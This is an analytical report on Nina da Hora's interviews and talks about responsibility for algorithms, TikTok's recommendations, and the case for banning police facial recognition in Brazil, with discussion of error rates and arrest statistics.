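# Nina da Hora's interviews and talks on AI, race and surveillance

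## Who Nina da Hora is and where they have spoken

Nina da Hora (born 1995), in full Ana Carolina da Hora, is a Brazilian computer scientist and digital-rights activist. They founded the Instituto da Hora, a non-profit that researches digital rights in Brazil. They are mainly concerned with how Black people are affected when companies and public bodies rely on automated systems, and they often discuss police use of facial recognition. In interviews, podcasts and talks, they have argued that people are responsible for what algorithms do and that governments should ban facial recognition. They coined the term "computational epistemicide" for the erasure of ways of knowing and living through the design of automated systems. This erasure is a theme of their essay in a 2025 special issue of SSIR Brasil, a magazine on social innovation.

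Sources differ on da Hora's pronouns. Mundaréu's *Roteiro episodio 2 Algoritmos* (2025), the script of a podcast episode from the State University of Campinas, uses "elu", a gender-neutral alternative to the Portuguese "ele" (he) and "ela" (she). Stanford CCSRE's *Nina Da Hora*, a profile from the university's centre for the study of race and ethnicity, uses "she", and da Hora opened a 2023 talk with "obrigada", the feminine form of "thank you". This report uses "they", the nearest English equivalent of "elu", because a programme introducing its own guest seems the better guide.

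### Training and public roles

Da Hora was teaching well before they had a degree. In 2016 they coordinated a project that taught programming to women, according to *Ana Carolina da Hora*, a biography in the online collection of Museu do Amanhã, a science museum in Rio de Janeiro. They later made a YouTube series, Computação sem Caô ("No Nonsense Computing"), which grew out of their attempt to explain algorithms to their grandmother, according to Instituto Serrapilheira, a private funder of Brazilian science. They also interview scientists and tell the history of African science on the podcast Ogunhê.

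Their first degree was in computer science, at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio). Their undergraduate thesis, *Ética em IA* (da Hora, 2021), is about racism in facial recognition and is unusual for a computing department. Its epigraph is W. E. B. Du Bois's remark that nobody could be a calm and impartial scientist while mobs lynched Black people. The thesis treats the problem as structural and proposes an ethical approach "and not a technical one". Da Hora warns early on that readers should expect openings for debate rather than objective results.

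Da Hora then turned to the technical side in a master's degree at the State University of Campinas (Unicamp). In A+ Alliance's *Nina da Hora*, a first-person entry in a global directory, da Hora describes research under the computer scientist Sandra Avila on finding and reducing bias in facial recognition. The two projects are in some tension, since a person who thinks the problem is structural might doubt that a better model will fix it. Da Hora's answer in the entry is to combine machine learning with ethics and activism. They were still a master's student when Mundaréu published its script in July 2025, and have since finished the degree.

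Da Hora's activism is based at the Instituto da Hora. They describe its purpose as promoting digital rights alongside Black and Indigenous communities, and it also runs courses. The conference paper *Tecnologia é sobre pessoas* (Xavier, 2025) gives an outside view, using interviews with course participants to examine how the institute and another anti-racist initiative, PretaLab, widen the debate on racism and technology.

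Da Hora has also advised TikTok, a court and a government. BrazilJS's *TikTok apresenta Conselho Consultivo de Segurança do Brasil*, an announcement on a site for web developers, lists da Hora among the five members of TikTok's Brazilian safety advisory council. The council meets TikTok's regional leaders every quarter to discuss subjects including child safety, mental health and human rights, and prepares a report with its observations. The appointment dates from about 2020 or 2021, because the Stanford CCSRE profile gives da Hora's age as 25 and says they joined "recently". Mundaréu still listed the role in 2025, but called the body an "ethics council". Other accounts call it a "security council", probably because the Portuguese word "segurança" means both safety and security. All three names appear to refer to the same body. The role is relevant to da Hora's comments on social networks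 because they advise one of the companies whose conduct they discuss.

For the 2022 general election, da Hora sat on the Transparency Commission of the Superior Electoral Court, which runs Brazil's elections. According to Museu do Amanhã, they evaluated the security and transparency of the electoral process.

The government role is a seat on the Council for Sustainable Economic and Social Development, which advises the Brazilian presidency and which Brazilians call the "Conselhão", or big council. According to a footnote in the printed version of da Hora's 2023 talk, the council has more than 240 members, all unpaid. That fits the A+ Alliance entry, where da Hora calls themself a volunteer adviser on technology, artificial intelligence and science. On a council that large, a seat is better evidence of standing than of influence over policy. It does mean that da Hora's 2023 comments on making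 platforms answerable for how they collect and spread information described a discussion then under way inside the council.

Da Hora has also been a researcher at the Center for Technology and Society of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university and think tank, and a columnist for the Brazilian edition of MIT Technology Review. They have written a book in Portuguese that explains algorithms to general readers. In 2024 they became a global fellow of the Ford Foundation. They belong to the campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get My Face Out of Your Sight"), which opposes facial recognition in policing.

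### Four terms

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for reaching a result. Da Hora usually explains this with a recipe, an example they tried on their grandmother. A cook follows the steps for a cake in order, as a computer follows a program. The example suits da Hora's argument about responsibility in large part because a recipe has no intentions and somebody wrote it.

Facial recognition software measures how similar a face in an image is to stored faces. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, a scholarly chapter on law and policy, reports that Brazilian public bodies have used it since at least 2011 without a general law to govern it, and that its use rose in 2018 and 2019.

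Da Hora's thesis explains in four steps how facial recognition software gets from a picture to a match, a process that matters for everything they say about the police. The system first finds the face, separates it from the background and marks points such as the eyes, nose and mouth. It then normalises the image by cropping the face to a standard frame and correcting for light. Next, it extracts features, turning the picture into data that a computer can compare. Finally, it looks for a match. To unlock a phone, the software compares the face in front of it with the owner's and returns a yes or a no. To identify a stranger, it compares one face with many in a database and looks for the closest. If the best score passes a threshold, the system returns an identity; otherwise, it returns "unknown". Da Hora adds that unlocking a phone is much easier because the owner cooperates and holds still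 less than a metre away. A person under a street camera is further away and may not know that a system is comparing their face with others.

A false positive is a match reported between two different people, such as a passer-by and a wanted person. An operator who lowers the match threshold will miss fewer wanted people but flag more strangers. No threshold removes both errors as long as some strangers look alike to the software.

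Algorithmic racism is racial inequality that automated systems produce or reinforce through their data, their design or the institutions that use them. Da Hora took the term from the Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva, whose definition the thesis quotes. Silva goes further, attributing the technologies to a white supremacist ideology in the West and adding that automation makes discrimination harder to identify. The broader definition lets a reader check data, design and institutions separately. The thesis describes how developers often start from a network that somebody else has trained, replace its last layers and train the new ones on their own pictures. If the original pictures included few Black faces, the weakness can carry over into a product whose makers never saw them. Inequality can also come from the institutions, since even a system that made equally few mistakes on every group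 would produce unequal results if the police used it mainly in Black neighbourhoods.

### The appearances, and how much of da Hora's own speech survives

The fullest record is da Hora's closing talk at the second Brazilian Meeting of Science Communicators, which they gave remotely because of an emergency. The organising committee's introduction to *Dossiê Encontro Brasileiro de Divulgadores de Ciência* (2024) dates the meeting to 8 and 9 September 2023. The text came out in November 2024 as da Hora (2024), in *Comunicação, Ciência e Política na internet*, and reads like a lightly edited transcript. It keeps the greetings to friends and a moment when da Hora catches themself calling the algorithm "he". It also has what look like transcription errors, such as "inteligência oficial" (official intelligence) where the sense requires "inteligência artificial", and "Twe" for the Ghanaian language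 Twi. So it's a good guide to the argument, but its spelling of names is unreliable. The text preserves qualifications that a reporter looking for a quotation would probably cut, such as da Hora's insistence that they are not demonising technology.

There is also a written record of the Mundaréu episode, but it is the script of a produced programme, with cues for music and sound effects. The presenters explain hardware and software before they bring da Hora in, so da Hora's contribution is part of a lesson that other people designed.

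Much less text is available from The Shift, a podcast on innovation by the journalists Cristina De Luca and Silvia Bassi. Its episode page briefly summarizes da Hora's view that the technology industry's lack of diversity feeds discriminatory systems, and that this can change but will take more dialogue. The page is undated, but its reading list includes two articles from 2019, so the conversation took place that year or later. The page also recommends Silva's work under the heading "Carol's references". Carol is presumably Ana Carolina da Hora.

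Two items from late 2025 concern the police. On 1 October, Conectas, a Brazilian human-rights organisation, published an interview under a headline that attributes to da Hora the view that weak regulation and inequality make the flaws of facial recognition worse. *Surveillance Algorithms*, an English-language feature without a byline, must be later because it mentions a large police raid in Rio at the end of that month. Its reporter chose three passages from da Hora and placed them alongside statements by other researchers. The first passage closely matches the Conectas headline, and da Hora had worked with Conectas on a report about police facial recognition. The two items may well come from a single conversation, so it would be unwise to count them as independent statements.

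| Date | Outlet or event | Language | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, 2019 or later | The Shift | Portuguese | Podcast conversation, with a short written summary | Diversity in technology and algorithmic bias |
| 8–9 September 2023 | Second Brazilian Meeting of Science Communicators | Portuguese | Remote closing talk; da Hora's text printed in November 2024 | Algorithms, social networks and public policy |
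| July 2025 | Mundaréu, series Conexão, episode 2 | Portuguese | Produced podcast with a published script | What algorithms are |
| 1 October 2025 | Conectas | English edition | Interview | Facial recognition, regulation and inequality |
| After October 2025 | *Surveillance Algorithms* | English | Feature with three quoted passages | Police facial recognition in Brazil |

The list is short for somebody who speaks in public so often, and its gaps are uneven. The records for 2022, when da Hora was on the electoral commission and winning prizes, are a profile that the Black women's organisation Geledés republished in March and a panel on Afrofuturism at Wired Festival Brasil. Museu do Amanhã records the panel's theme but none of da Hora's words. Almost two years separate the talk to science communicators from the Mundaréu episode, a period in which text generators such as ChatGPT became ordinary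 tools. The evidence for 2026 is an essay in the journal *Arcos Design* that extends the idea of computational epistemicide to images.

This makes it hard to date any change of mind precisely. A position that first appears in 2025 could be new that year, or da Hora could have been repeating it on stage since 2022. Da Hora also addressed different audiences, writing the thesis for examiners in a computing department, giving the talk to people who explain science for a living, and speaking on Mundaréu to listeners who had just learned what hardware is. Some of what looks like development between 2021 and 2025 will be da Hora adapting to the audience. Comparisons are safest when they rest on the thesis and the 2023 talk, the two long texts in da Hora's own words, and weakest when one side is a headline or a sentence chosen by a reporter.

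## Who is responsible for what algorithms do

Da Hora's argument about responsibility starts from a cake recipe they used to explain algorithms to their grandmother, a teacher and a good cook. The flour and eggs, da Hora told her, are variables, and each holds a piece of information. The code acts on the variables the way a cook breaks the eggs over the flour and beats the mixture until it thickens, and the cake is the result. The algorithm is the way the programmer thinks out those instructions. Da Hora used the same example in the video series Computação sem Caô, according to Instituto Serrapilheira.

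Da Hora told the story again on Mundaréu in 2025. The episode's two presenters, who were secondary-school students on a research scheme at Unicamp, helped write its script, Chemin, dos Santos and da Silva's *INVISIBILIDADE*. One of them added that a candidate who plans the morning of a university entrance exam, from the alarm clock to comfortable clothes, is also following an algorithm.

The cake is a common example in Brazilian computing classes. Nakamura and Tori (2015) also use it in *PCS 2190*, notes for a course at the University of São Paulo, where they list the steps from creaming the egg yolks with sugar to baking until the dough browns. They emphasize that the steps must be well defined, in order and finite in time, while da Hora emphasizes the person who thinks of them.

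The recipe comparison fits some software better than others. When a system learns from data, its programmers write the training procedure, and the data then determine the numbers that produce each output. Nobody at TikTok writes an instruction to show a particular dance video to a particular teenager. The programmers are more like a cook who writes a method for inventing recipes and can't say how every cake will turn out. They still wrote the method, but the comparison doesn't show whether they could have foreseen the result.

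### The argument of the 2023 talk

Da Hora discussed responsibility for algorithms at most length in their closing talk to science communicators in September 2023. Da Hora said that an algorithm is neither an individual nor an entity, and that it has no experiences and makes no decisions. Yet people talk as if it did, and da Hora had noticed colleagues at conferences using a personal pronoun for it. Da Hora thought this was partly why people struggle to connect algorithms with the corporations and developers behind them. If we speak of algorithms as alive, da Hora said, we fail to hold responsible "the human hands that are building this". So the people who build the tools and decide which ones reach the public should answer for the results.

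In the talk, da Hora applied the same reasoning to the word "learning". They said they had made an effort to describe artificial intelligence without it, even though the field calls its own methods "machine learning". They explained that machines improve by running exhaustively through enormous amounts of data, while people learn a good deal during pauses, from experience or over a conversation in a bar. In their view, using one word for both gives the public a slightly romanticized idea of the technology. Da Hora credited part of this reasoning to Naruhodo!, a Brazilian science podcast.

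The contrast is fair, but it shows only that machines and people learn differently. In the technical sense, a program learns if its performance on a task improves with data, and nothing in the talk suggests that programs can't do this. Da Hora also found the word hard to avoid. Shortly after explaining why they avoid it, they said that algorithms "learn by exhaustion".

Such slips bear on the claim that personal language hides the makers. On Mundaréu, da Hora said that the algorithm "needs to absorb" prejudiced content because that content generates profit. This gives software a need, but she had named TikTok's business model as the cause in the previous sentence, so the company's role is clear. The blurb for her 2025 essay in SSIR Brasil, which the magazine's editors may have written, says that algorithms "carry" a history of exclusion in their code and doesn't mention a maker. Personal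 language hides the makers mainly when the speaker leaves them out, and a flat technical phrase such as "the system flagged him" hides them just as well.

### Do agents make decisions?

The claim that algorithms make no decisions was easier to defend in 2023 than it is now. In 2026, AI agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, often finish software work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. When an agent hits an error and switches to another approach, it decides, in the ordinary sense of the word, among options that no person listed for it.

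Da Hora has a possible reply. RNP's *Experts discuss the impact of generative AI on education* (2023), a report by Brazil's academic network on a panel it organised that May, quotes da Hora as "a little skeptical" that machines will replace people, because a creative process can't be seen "only in the result". By the same reasoning, an agent could produce the same result as a human decision without having decided anything. If a decision requires experience, and agents have none, da Hora's claim still holds, but only as a point about what the word "decision" means, and it no longer identifies who controlled the outcome.

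Da Hora's conclusion doesn't need that premise. Employees make decisions, and their employers often have to answer for them. The conclusion does require that somebody chose to build and release the system, had some control over what it could do, and could have foreseen the kind of harm that followed. Foresight is the difficult condition, because no developer can list everything an agent will do over a day's work, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have known. But a developer can know that an agent will sometimes act badly, and can choose what it has permission to access and how much to test it before release. An argument based on control would apply both to agents and to algorithms that work like recipes.

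The worry that the people who make algorithms stay hidden has become more pressing. As it becomes more natural to say that an AI agent decided something, companies can more easily blame the agent for the damage.

It is harder to say which people should be held responsible. At different points in the talk, da Hora names the platforms that collect and spread information, the people who build the tools, and the people who use them to manipulate others, and these can be three different parties. Da Hora's discussion of deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, shows why the distinction matters. They said that the same techniques are used in Photoshop and photo filters, and that designers regard them as a great advance. For da Hora, the problem starts when somebody manipulates an image to discredit democracy. On that account the user is chiefly to blame, whereas a company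 is responsible for what its platform chooses to promote. The Portuguese verb da Hora uses, "responsabilizar", is also ambiguous, since it can mean blaming people morally or making them legally liable.

Da Hora also holds their own profession responsible. They said some apps that make a face look older or younger are a way for computer scientists and start-ups to collect pictures from many countries and train algorithms on them. They asked why "we" do this and answered that we do it because we can.

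The idea of structural racism makes responsibility even harder to assign. Da Hora's thesis called algorithmic racism structural, and the researchers in Folha de S.Paulo's *Racismo algorítmico é falha estrutural, não técnica, afirmam pesquisadoras* (2026) likewise deny that biased image searches and mistaken facial matches are isolated errors by the platforms. If a whole society produced the problem, a company can argue that it merely inherited it. That argument is weak when the company chose the data and sold the product, but it's stronger for an engineer who adapted somebody else's model. In her talk, da Hora leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

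### Claims about power

In the talk, da Hora said that a closed group makes the decisions about AI tools, led mostly by white men "who really believe in the idea of eugenicist theory", the belief that some human stock is better and that society should favour it. According to her, these men work strategically to discredit their opponents, recognise only people like themselves as part of society, and see Brazil and the rest of Latin America as a laboratory. She said money lets them turn their technical knowledge into influence over governments.

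Da Hora supports very little of this. To support a charge as serious as eugenicist belief, she would need to name a member of the group and quote something they wrote, but she does neither in the talk. She gives no figures for the claim that white men predominate, though it would be easy to check. Calling Latin America a laboratory implies that companies try things there that they would not try at home, but she gives no example of a company doing so. She does point to the effects of text generators such as ChatGPT on copyright, creative work and research, where some conferences had restricted their use. Those effects are real, but one would also expect them from companies that only wanted to sell a popular product, so they aren't evidence of eugenicist belief.

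Da Hora was more careful about elections. They said that fake audio and deepfakes had strongly influenced opinion in Brazil's 2018 and 2022 elections, but that these had worsened the country's political polarisation rather than caused it, because false material now spreads faster. This is more plausible than saying that the fakes caused polarisation, but da Hora gave no measurements in the talk and described no particular fake.

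Da Hora had said much the same four months earlier, according to the RNP report. They cited Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data and worked for Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and said that false news now spreads too quickly for moderators to prevent its effects. (The report dates the election to 2018, but it took place in 2016 and the scandal broke in 2018.) The case is good evidence that a firm misused personal data for politics, but it is much less certain how many votes it changed.

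If a closed group makes the decisions, one remedy is a more diverse industry, which da Hora discussed on The Shift. The episode's written summary mentions their work teaching digital skills to young people from poor outlying districts and state schools, which would in time change who becomes a developer. Two articles on the reading list are about using AI to reduce bias, one of them in hiring decisions, which would give software a role in choosing developers.

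A more diverse team would probably notice some failures sooner, such as a camera that works badly on dark skin, but diversity doesn't by itself make anybody answerable for what an algorithm does. The team would still work to the same deadlines and sell to the same customers, and a Black engineer on a police contract may have no power to refuse it.

### Ghana NLP

The best-supported part of the talk is its counterexample, Ghana NLP, a project that builds translation tools for African languages using natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Da Hora introduced the project by describing how European colonisers suppressed local languages and taught their own. In da Hora's account, people in Ghana had concluded that they could neither stop nor ban the technology, so computer scientists, linguists and volunteers used it to translate English into the suppressed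 languages. Da Hora called this a way of reducing the damage done by colonisation, and wanted Brazilians to learn from it without copying it and to stop taking the United States as their model.

Some details in the printed talk are doubtful. It gives the rescued language as "Kehaya", which is almost certainly Khaya, the name of Ghana NLP's translation app. It also describes languages as lost, but Twi and Yoruba each have many millions of speakers, who lacked software that worked in their languages.

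The example still gives good support to da Hora's statement that the problem isn't the technology, because it shows people outside the dominant companies using similar techniques for their own purpose. The statement is harder to reconcile with their call, in the same talk, for a ban on facial recognition.

### What da Hora says about TikTok

On Mundaréu, da Hora applied their ideas to one company in detail. They began with the recommendation system, the software that chooses what a user sees next. If da Hora recommends a horror novel to a friend, the friend may later see that book online, or another by the same author, or something else in the genre. Personalisation refines the choice by working out what each person likes, so that the system can offer more of it and hold their attention.

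Advertising adds a commercial aim. Da Hora said here that "they" had somehow heard the conversation about the book, and that the book would then turn up on a shopping site. Da Hora gave no evidence that apps listen in, and a company hardly needs to when it can gather data by other means. The presenters had already listed what TikTok collects, including age, location, likes and screen time. Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, found that TikTok let people browse without an account or an age check, and collected data from children under 13 to tailor their videos and deliver advertisements.

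Da Hora thought TikTok was distinctive in how it makes things go viral by region. The "For You" feed also shows whatever people in a country are discussing that week, even if it has little to do with the user's tastes. Da Hora added that the company changes the algorithm every month and sometimes every week, so researchers are still working out how it operates. Any description of it, including theirs, may quickly go out of date.

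They then explained why arguing with racist posts can spread them. A user who stops to read a racist video's comments and writes an angry reply has given the system two signs of interest. The system then shows more videos on the theme, and the user meets more people who engage with it. The reply also adds to the post's comment count, which can help it reach strangers. Da Hora said this had happened to people who were studying how to combat racism on TikTok. Those people went in to argue and got stuck in a loop, and the prejudice gained more engagement than they did.

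Brasil de Fato's *Piada, algoritmo e lucro* (2026), an interview with the researcher Luiz Valério Trindade, opens with a defence that went wrong in a different way. A user defended a Black woman who was being attacked online by writing that she was so pretty she didn't even look Black.

The mechanism da Hora describes is plausible, but their evidence is an anecdote about unnamed people. How much a hostile comment helps a post depends on the weight TikTok gives to comments, which outsiders can't inspect. TikTok's rules also prohibit hateful behaviour, so it will remove some racist posts however many replies they attract. Da Hora's claim that prejudice is part of the business model is best read as a claim about incentives, since TikTok earns money from attention and prejudice attracts it. This doesn't show that anyone there set out to promote racism, but on da Hora's view of responsibility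 the company would be responsible anyway, because it chose to reward engagement and can see what it promotes as a result.

### Harm mitigation and the advisory seat

Even so, da Hora tells science communicators to stay on social networks. In the 2023 talk, they said they had often heard after the pandemic that using the platforms was "insane" because it gives data to large corporations that might use it to boost disinformation. Da Hora defended staying as harm mitigation, arguing that people who want to reduce the damage have to use the tools they have. Newspapers often charge for access, schools and universities reach a limited public, and Brazil has few other places for such conversations.

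Their main example was the Covid-19 pandemic, when scientists and activists used the networks to pressure the Ministry of Health. Da Hora admitted that the campaign had limited success, but credited it with prompting the Senate's inquiry into the government's pandemic response. That probably gives the campaign too much credit, since the Senate opened the inquiry only after a Supreme Court order.

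The argument justifies using the networks only as long as the alternatives are worse and the good outweighs the harm. The Mundaréu episode suggests a practical limit, which is that communicators can post their own videos about racism and leave the racist ones alone. Even that doesn't suit everybody. One presenter still used TikTok for dance, clothes and music, but the other had closed her account because it kept showing her discriminatory videos.

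Da Hora's seat on TikTok's safety council gives them an interest in the question. The council can make formal recommendations, and the announcement on BrazilJS profiles six members, although its opening list has only five. TikTok benefits too, because having a well-known critic on the council makes its statements about consulting experts more convincing, whether or not it follows the critic's advice. In a presentation on the electoral court's website, TikTok cites dialogue with the Brazilian council among its consultations with experts. When it announced a similar council for sub-Saharan Africa, TikTok (2024) called the members independent experts and described the advice of its existing councils as "invaluable" in shaping policy.

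There is little sign that sitting on the council has softened what da Hora says about TikTok. They told Chemin and colleagues that racist content makes the company money. They also joked that people expect a council member either to perform little dances or to know the company's secrets, and that da Hora did neither. Their knowledge came from published research, including another council member's work on disinformation.

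If that is so, the seat gives da Hora less inside knowledge than a listener might assume, and the public cannot judge what da Hora achieves with it. The 2023 talk is more awkward. In it, da Hora named TikTok among the networks that communicators use and defended using them, but the printed text doesn't mention the seat. The Mundaréu presenters, by contrast, told their listeners about it when they introduced da Hora.

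## Facial recognition and the case for a ban

In the 2023 talk, da Hora favoured banning facial recognition "not only in public security, but also in other spaces". This is a harder line than da Hora takes on social networks, where the advice to science communicators is to stay and limit the damage. The remark was one sentence in a discussion of deepfakes. Da Hora assumed the audience already knew this position, and neither argued for it nor named the other spaces.

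The campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira, to which da Hora belongs, calls for a narrower ban that covers public security. It began in June 2022 at Brazil's internet forum, according to IHU (2023), a Jesuit university institute that published an interview with the campaign's coordinator. The same month, the Senate received by email *Carta aberta pelo banimento total do uso das tecnologias digitais* (2022), an open letter from Coalizão Direitos na Rede, the digital-rights coalition behind the campaign. *Para quais rostos as câmeras apontam?*, a study of this and two similar campaigns, concludes that they have widened the debate but still need to reach people who are seldom online, many of whom are among the cameras' main targets.

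Almost everything da Hora has said in support of a ban concerns the police, so a wider ban needs its own arguments. Jornal de Brasília's *Dono de celular terá de fazer reconhecimento facial para não perder linha* (2026), for example, describes a new procedure in which mobile-phone customers must pass a facial check to keep their lines. If the software fails to recognise a customer, they may lose their phone number, but the police are not involved.

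### Da Hora's four arguments

Da Hora gave reasons for a ban in two items from late 2025. The Conectas headline, that weak regulation and inequality "exacerbate flaws in facial recognition in Brazil", implies that the software is already flawed and that conditions in Brazil make it worse. A reader could accept this and still prefer strict regulation to a ban.

The feature *Surveillance Algorithms* quotes three passages from da Hora. In the first, they make the same point and add that police forces use the systems without transparency. In the second, they say that the technology has already been used to monitor football supporters, protests and street Carnival parades, and that this discourages protest. They add that young Black people and residents of poor outlying districts are the main targets of police action, so higher error rates for Black faces reinforce "an already violent situation".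 In the third, they recall Brazil's history of authoritarian surveillance, from the military dictatorship to recent operations at protests.

These passages contain four arguments, about error rates, police violence, protest and the lack of a law. It helps to ask which would still hold if the software never made a mistake.

If facial recognition made no mistakes, the argument about error rates would disappear, and the argument about police violence would lose its most sympathetic cases. One is that of Gildeane Taislane Santos, which opens the feature. In November 2023, military police surrounded her at a music festival in Aracaju, smashed her glass and took her to a station because a system had mistaken her for a wanted person. Her parents had to bring her identity card to prove who she was. But correct matches also send armed officers to people. The preface to *De Olho nos Vigilantes* (2025),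 a report by INCLO, an international network of civil-liberties organisations, describes a pregnant woman whom a system identified in a public health clinic. According to press reports cited there, the officers' aggressive handling brought on an early birth. The preface doesn't call the match wrong. Anyone who thinks that people with warrants against them should still be able to see a doctor has a reason to object to facial recognition in clinics, however accurate it is.

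Even if facial recognition were perfectly accurate, the chilling effect would remain and probably get worse, since protesters have more to fear from a camera that always recognises them. The missing law would also remain a problem, but Congress could pass one, so that argument supports a moratorium better than a permanent ban.

So a permanent ban depends heavily on the chilling effect, for which da Hora offers little evidence. They don't say which protests the police monitored, or point to anybody who stayed at home because of it. Article 19 (2023), an organisation that defends free expression, also discusses the effect as a danger of mass biometric surveillance. Firmer evidence comes from two cases in other countries, neither of which depended on a false match. An Argentine court found the system in Buenos Aires unconstitutional. A policy brief for T20 Brasil, a forum of think tanks from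 the G20 countries, notes that the system had allowed access to biometric data on activists, judges and journalists who weren't its targets. INCLO cites the case of Nikolay Glukhin, whom Russian police traced with facial recognition after he protested alone in the Moscow metro. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in his favour in 2023.

Brazil's data-protection law exempts public security and leaves it to a separate law that Congress has never passed, so the national data authority has no direct power over police projects. In *'Failure' as a Space of Critique and Imagination*, Lobato and Lima (2025) describe facial recognition expanding through unregulated pilots and opaque partnerships with companies. The Justice Ministry set some rules in a 2025 ordinance, the subject of *Portaria MJSP Nº961/2025 e o reconhecimento facial no Brasil*, but a minister can replace an ordinance without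 asking Congress.

### The 90% figure

*Surveillance Algorithms* introduces da Hora's warning with the best-known figure in the Brazilian debate, that Black people account for more than 90% of arrests based on facial recognition. The feature uses the present tense, but the figure dates from 2019. Brasil de Fato reported that a research network, the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, counted 151 such arrests in Bahia, Rio de Janeiro, Santa Catarina and Paraíba. Other accounts apply the same percentage to different groups. Rápido no Ar's *Reconhecimento facial está presente em todos os estados do Brasil* gives 184 arrests for 2019, and Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* applies the percentage to people accused of non-violent crimes.

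The base is also only 42 people. The figures that the network published in 2019 covered 151 people, but it knew the race of only those 42, of whom 38 were Black.

Black people seem overrepresented at 90%. Brazilian statistics usually count people who describe themselves as black or brown as Black, and on that basis the 2022 census gives about 80% for Bahia, 64% for Paraíba, 58% for Rio and 23% for Santa Catarina. About half of the arrests took place in Bahia and more than a third in Rio, and weighting all the states by their arrests gives an expected share of roughly two-thirds. If most of the 42 came from Bahia, though, much of the gap between that share and 90% disappears.

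A more useful comparison would be with people whom police arrested on warrants in the same cities and months without the cameras, but the 90% figure comes without one. Brazil's prison population, roughly two-thirds Black in 2019, is a poor substitute because it is a national average and the arrests were concentrated in Bahia.

Even that comparison wouldn't measure the software's errors, because the 151 arrests include correct matches. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at the monitoring project O Panóptico, told the feature's reporter that the systems use a national database of people with outstanding warrants. If courts issue most warrants against Black people, even flawless software will lead the police mostly to Black people. The list can also affect errors. The software tends to score people of the same race, sex and age as more similar, so a young Black man has more possible false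 matches on a list full of young Black men. The 90% figure is therefore better evidence of inequality in policing than of the higher error rates that da Hora mentions.

### Error rates for Black faces

Brasil de Fato also cites a 2018 study in which, it reports, software failed to identify Black women 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time. The numbers come from *Gender Shades*, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. These are the highest error rates any of the programs had for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The study is good evidence that developers had neglected darker-skinned women. But mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from matching her to a fugitive, so the study doesn't measure how often a police camera will pick out the wrong person.

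Tests of face-matching software support da Hora. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms and found that, when comparing pairs of pictures, many made false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The differences were much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on software that police use to search stored photographs. At one setting, it returned false positives in 0.04% of searches for white people, 5.5% for Black people and nearly 10% for Black women. Searching stored photographs is different from scanning a Brazilian street with a live camera, but the result makes it hard to argue that the problem ended with the software of 2018.

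Brazilian evidence on this point is thinner. Pablo Nunes, who coordinates CESeC, the research centre that runs O Panóptico, wrote in his September 2025 slides *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas* that studies from that year show bias persisting despite technical progress. He also counted 442 projects in Brazil that could watch 87 million people. In the opinion piece *Smart Sampa samba em seus erros*, Miguel (2026) objects that nobody can tell whether São Paulo's system repeats the racism of the police, because it is a "black box".

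### Why an accurate camera can still stop the wrong people

Facial recognition software with a small error rate can produce more false alerts than true ones when few of the people it scans are wanted. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The software detects 9 of the 10 and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so it wrongly flags about 100 of the other 99,990. It classifies 99.9% of the passers-by correctly, but only 9 of its roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are right.

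Now let the crowd and the error rates vary by race, ignoring the ten wanted people.

| Black share of the crowd | False-positive rate, Black people | False-positive rate, others | False alerts, Black people | False alerts, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50 | 50 |
| 50% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 75 | 25 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80 | 20 |
| 80% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 120 | 10 |

In the third row, the software produces false alerts at the same rate for everyone, but Black people still account for four-fifths of them because of where the police put the camera. Rio's authorities started in Copacabana and later proposed cameras for Jacarezinho, a favela where a police raid had killed 28 people, as Brasil de Fato reported. Moving a camera from the second crowd to the fourth also raises total false alerts from 100 to 130, because the software scans more of the faces it misidentifies most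 often.

The example doesn't prove that real systems perform this badly. With a false-positive rate of 0.001%, the first crowd would produce one false alert for every nine true ones. A careful operator can also discard a bad match before it leads to an arrest, but operators may not always be careful. INCLO's preface describes an 80-year-old Black man whom clinic cameras in São Paulo misidentified in 2025 as a white man accused of rape. The police took 10 hours to release him.

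### The case for the cameras

São Paulo's city government reports the most impressive figures. In *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*, an announcement from October 2026, the Prefeitura de São Paulo credits its camera programme Smart Sampa with returning 3,629 fugitives to prison and helping the police make 6,850 arrests in the act. The programme has 50,000 cameras and a website with a running count of arrests, the "Prisômetro". Farias (2026) reports in *Prefeitura de SP lança helicóptero com câmera para reconhecimento facial* that in June 2026 the city also announced a helicopter that it would connect to the programme.

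Most of the 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act could probably have happened under a ban, because they require a camera and a person watching but not a face match. The 3,629 fugitives are the relevant figure, and finding people whom a judge has ordered arrested is a real benefit. But the figure doesn't show how many of them the police would have found anyway, or how many other people they stopped by mistake. The seriousness of the offences also matters. Of the few states that supplied data, Bahia reported the most arrests, and more than half of them were for minor crimes, according to research by CESeC and the policy laboratory Lapin that the feature cites.

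Supporters also claim 95% accuracy, according to Daniel Edler Duarte, a researcher quoted in the feature. He replies that there would still be thousands of errors. The percentage is of little use until supporters say what it measures. If it means that the software wrongly flags 5% of innocent people, Duarte is right, because the illustrative crowd would produce about 5,000 false alerts, enough to overwhelm any police force. But supporters may mean that 95% of alerts prove correct, which would be a far better system.

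Lima replies that in Salvador crime has not improved and police killings have risen, although the local government considers the project a success. Bahia's current contract costs about $126 million. The lack of improvement in crime is evidence against the promise that cameras would make the city safer, but it can't show that they failed, since crime might have been worse without them. The rise in police killings also doesn't show that facial recognition caused them. By the feature's count, the October 2025 raid in Rio killed more than 130 people, but the feature doesn't connect those deaths to a facial match.

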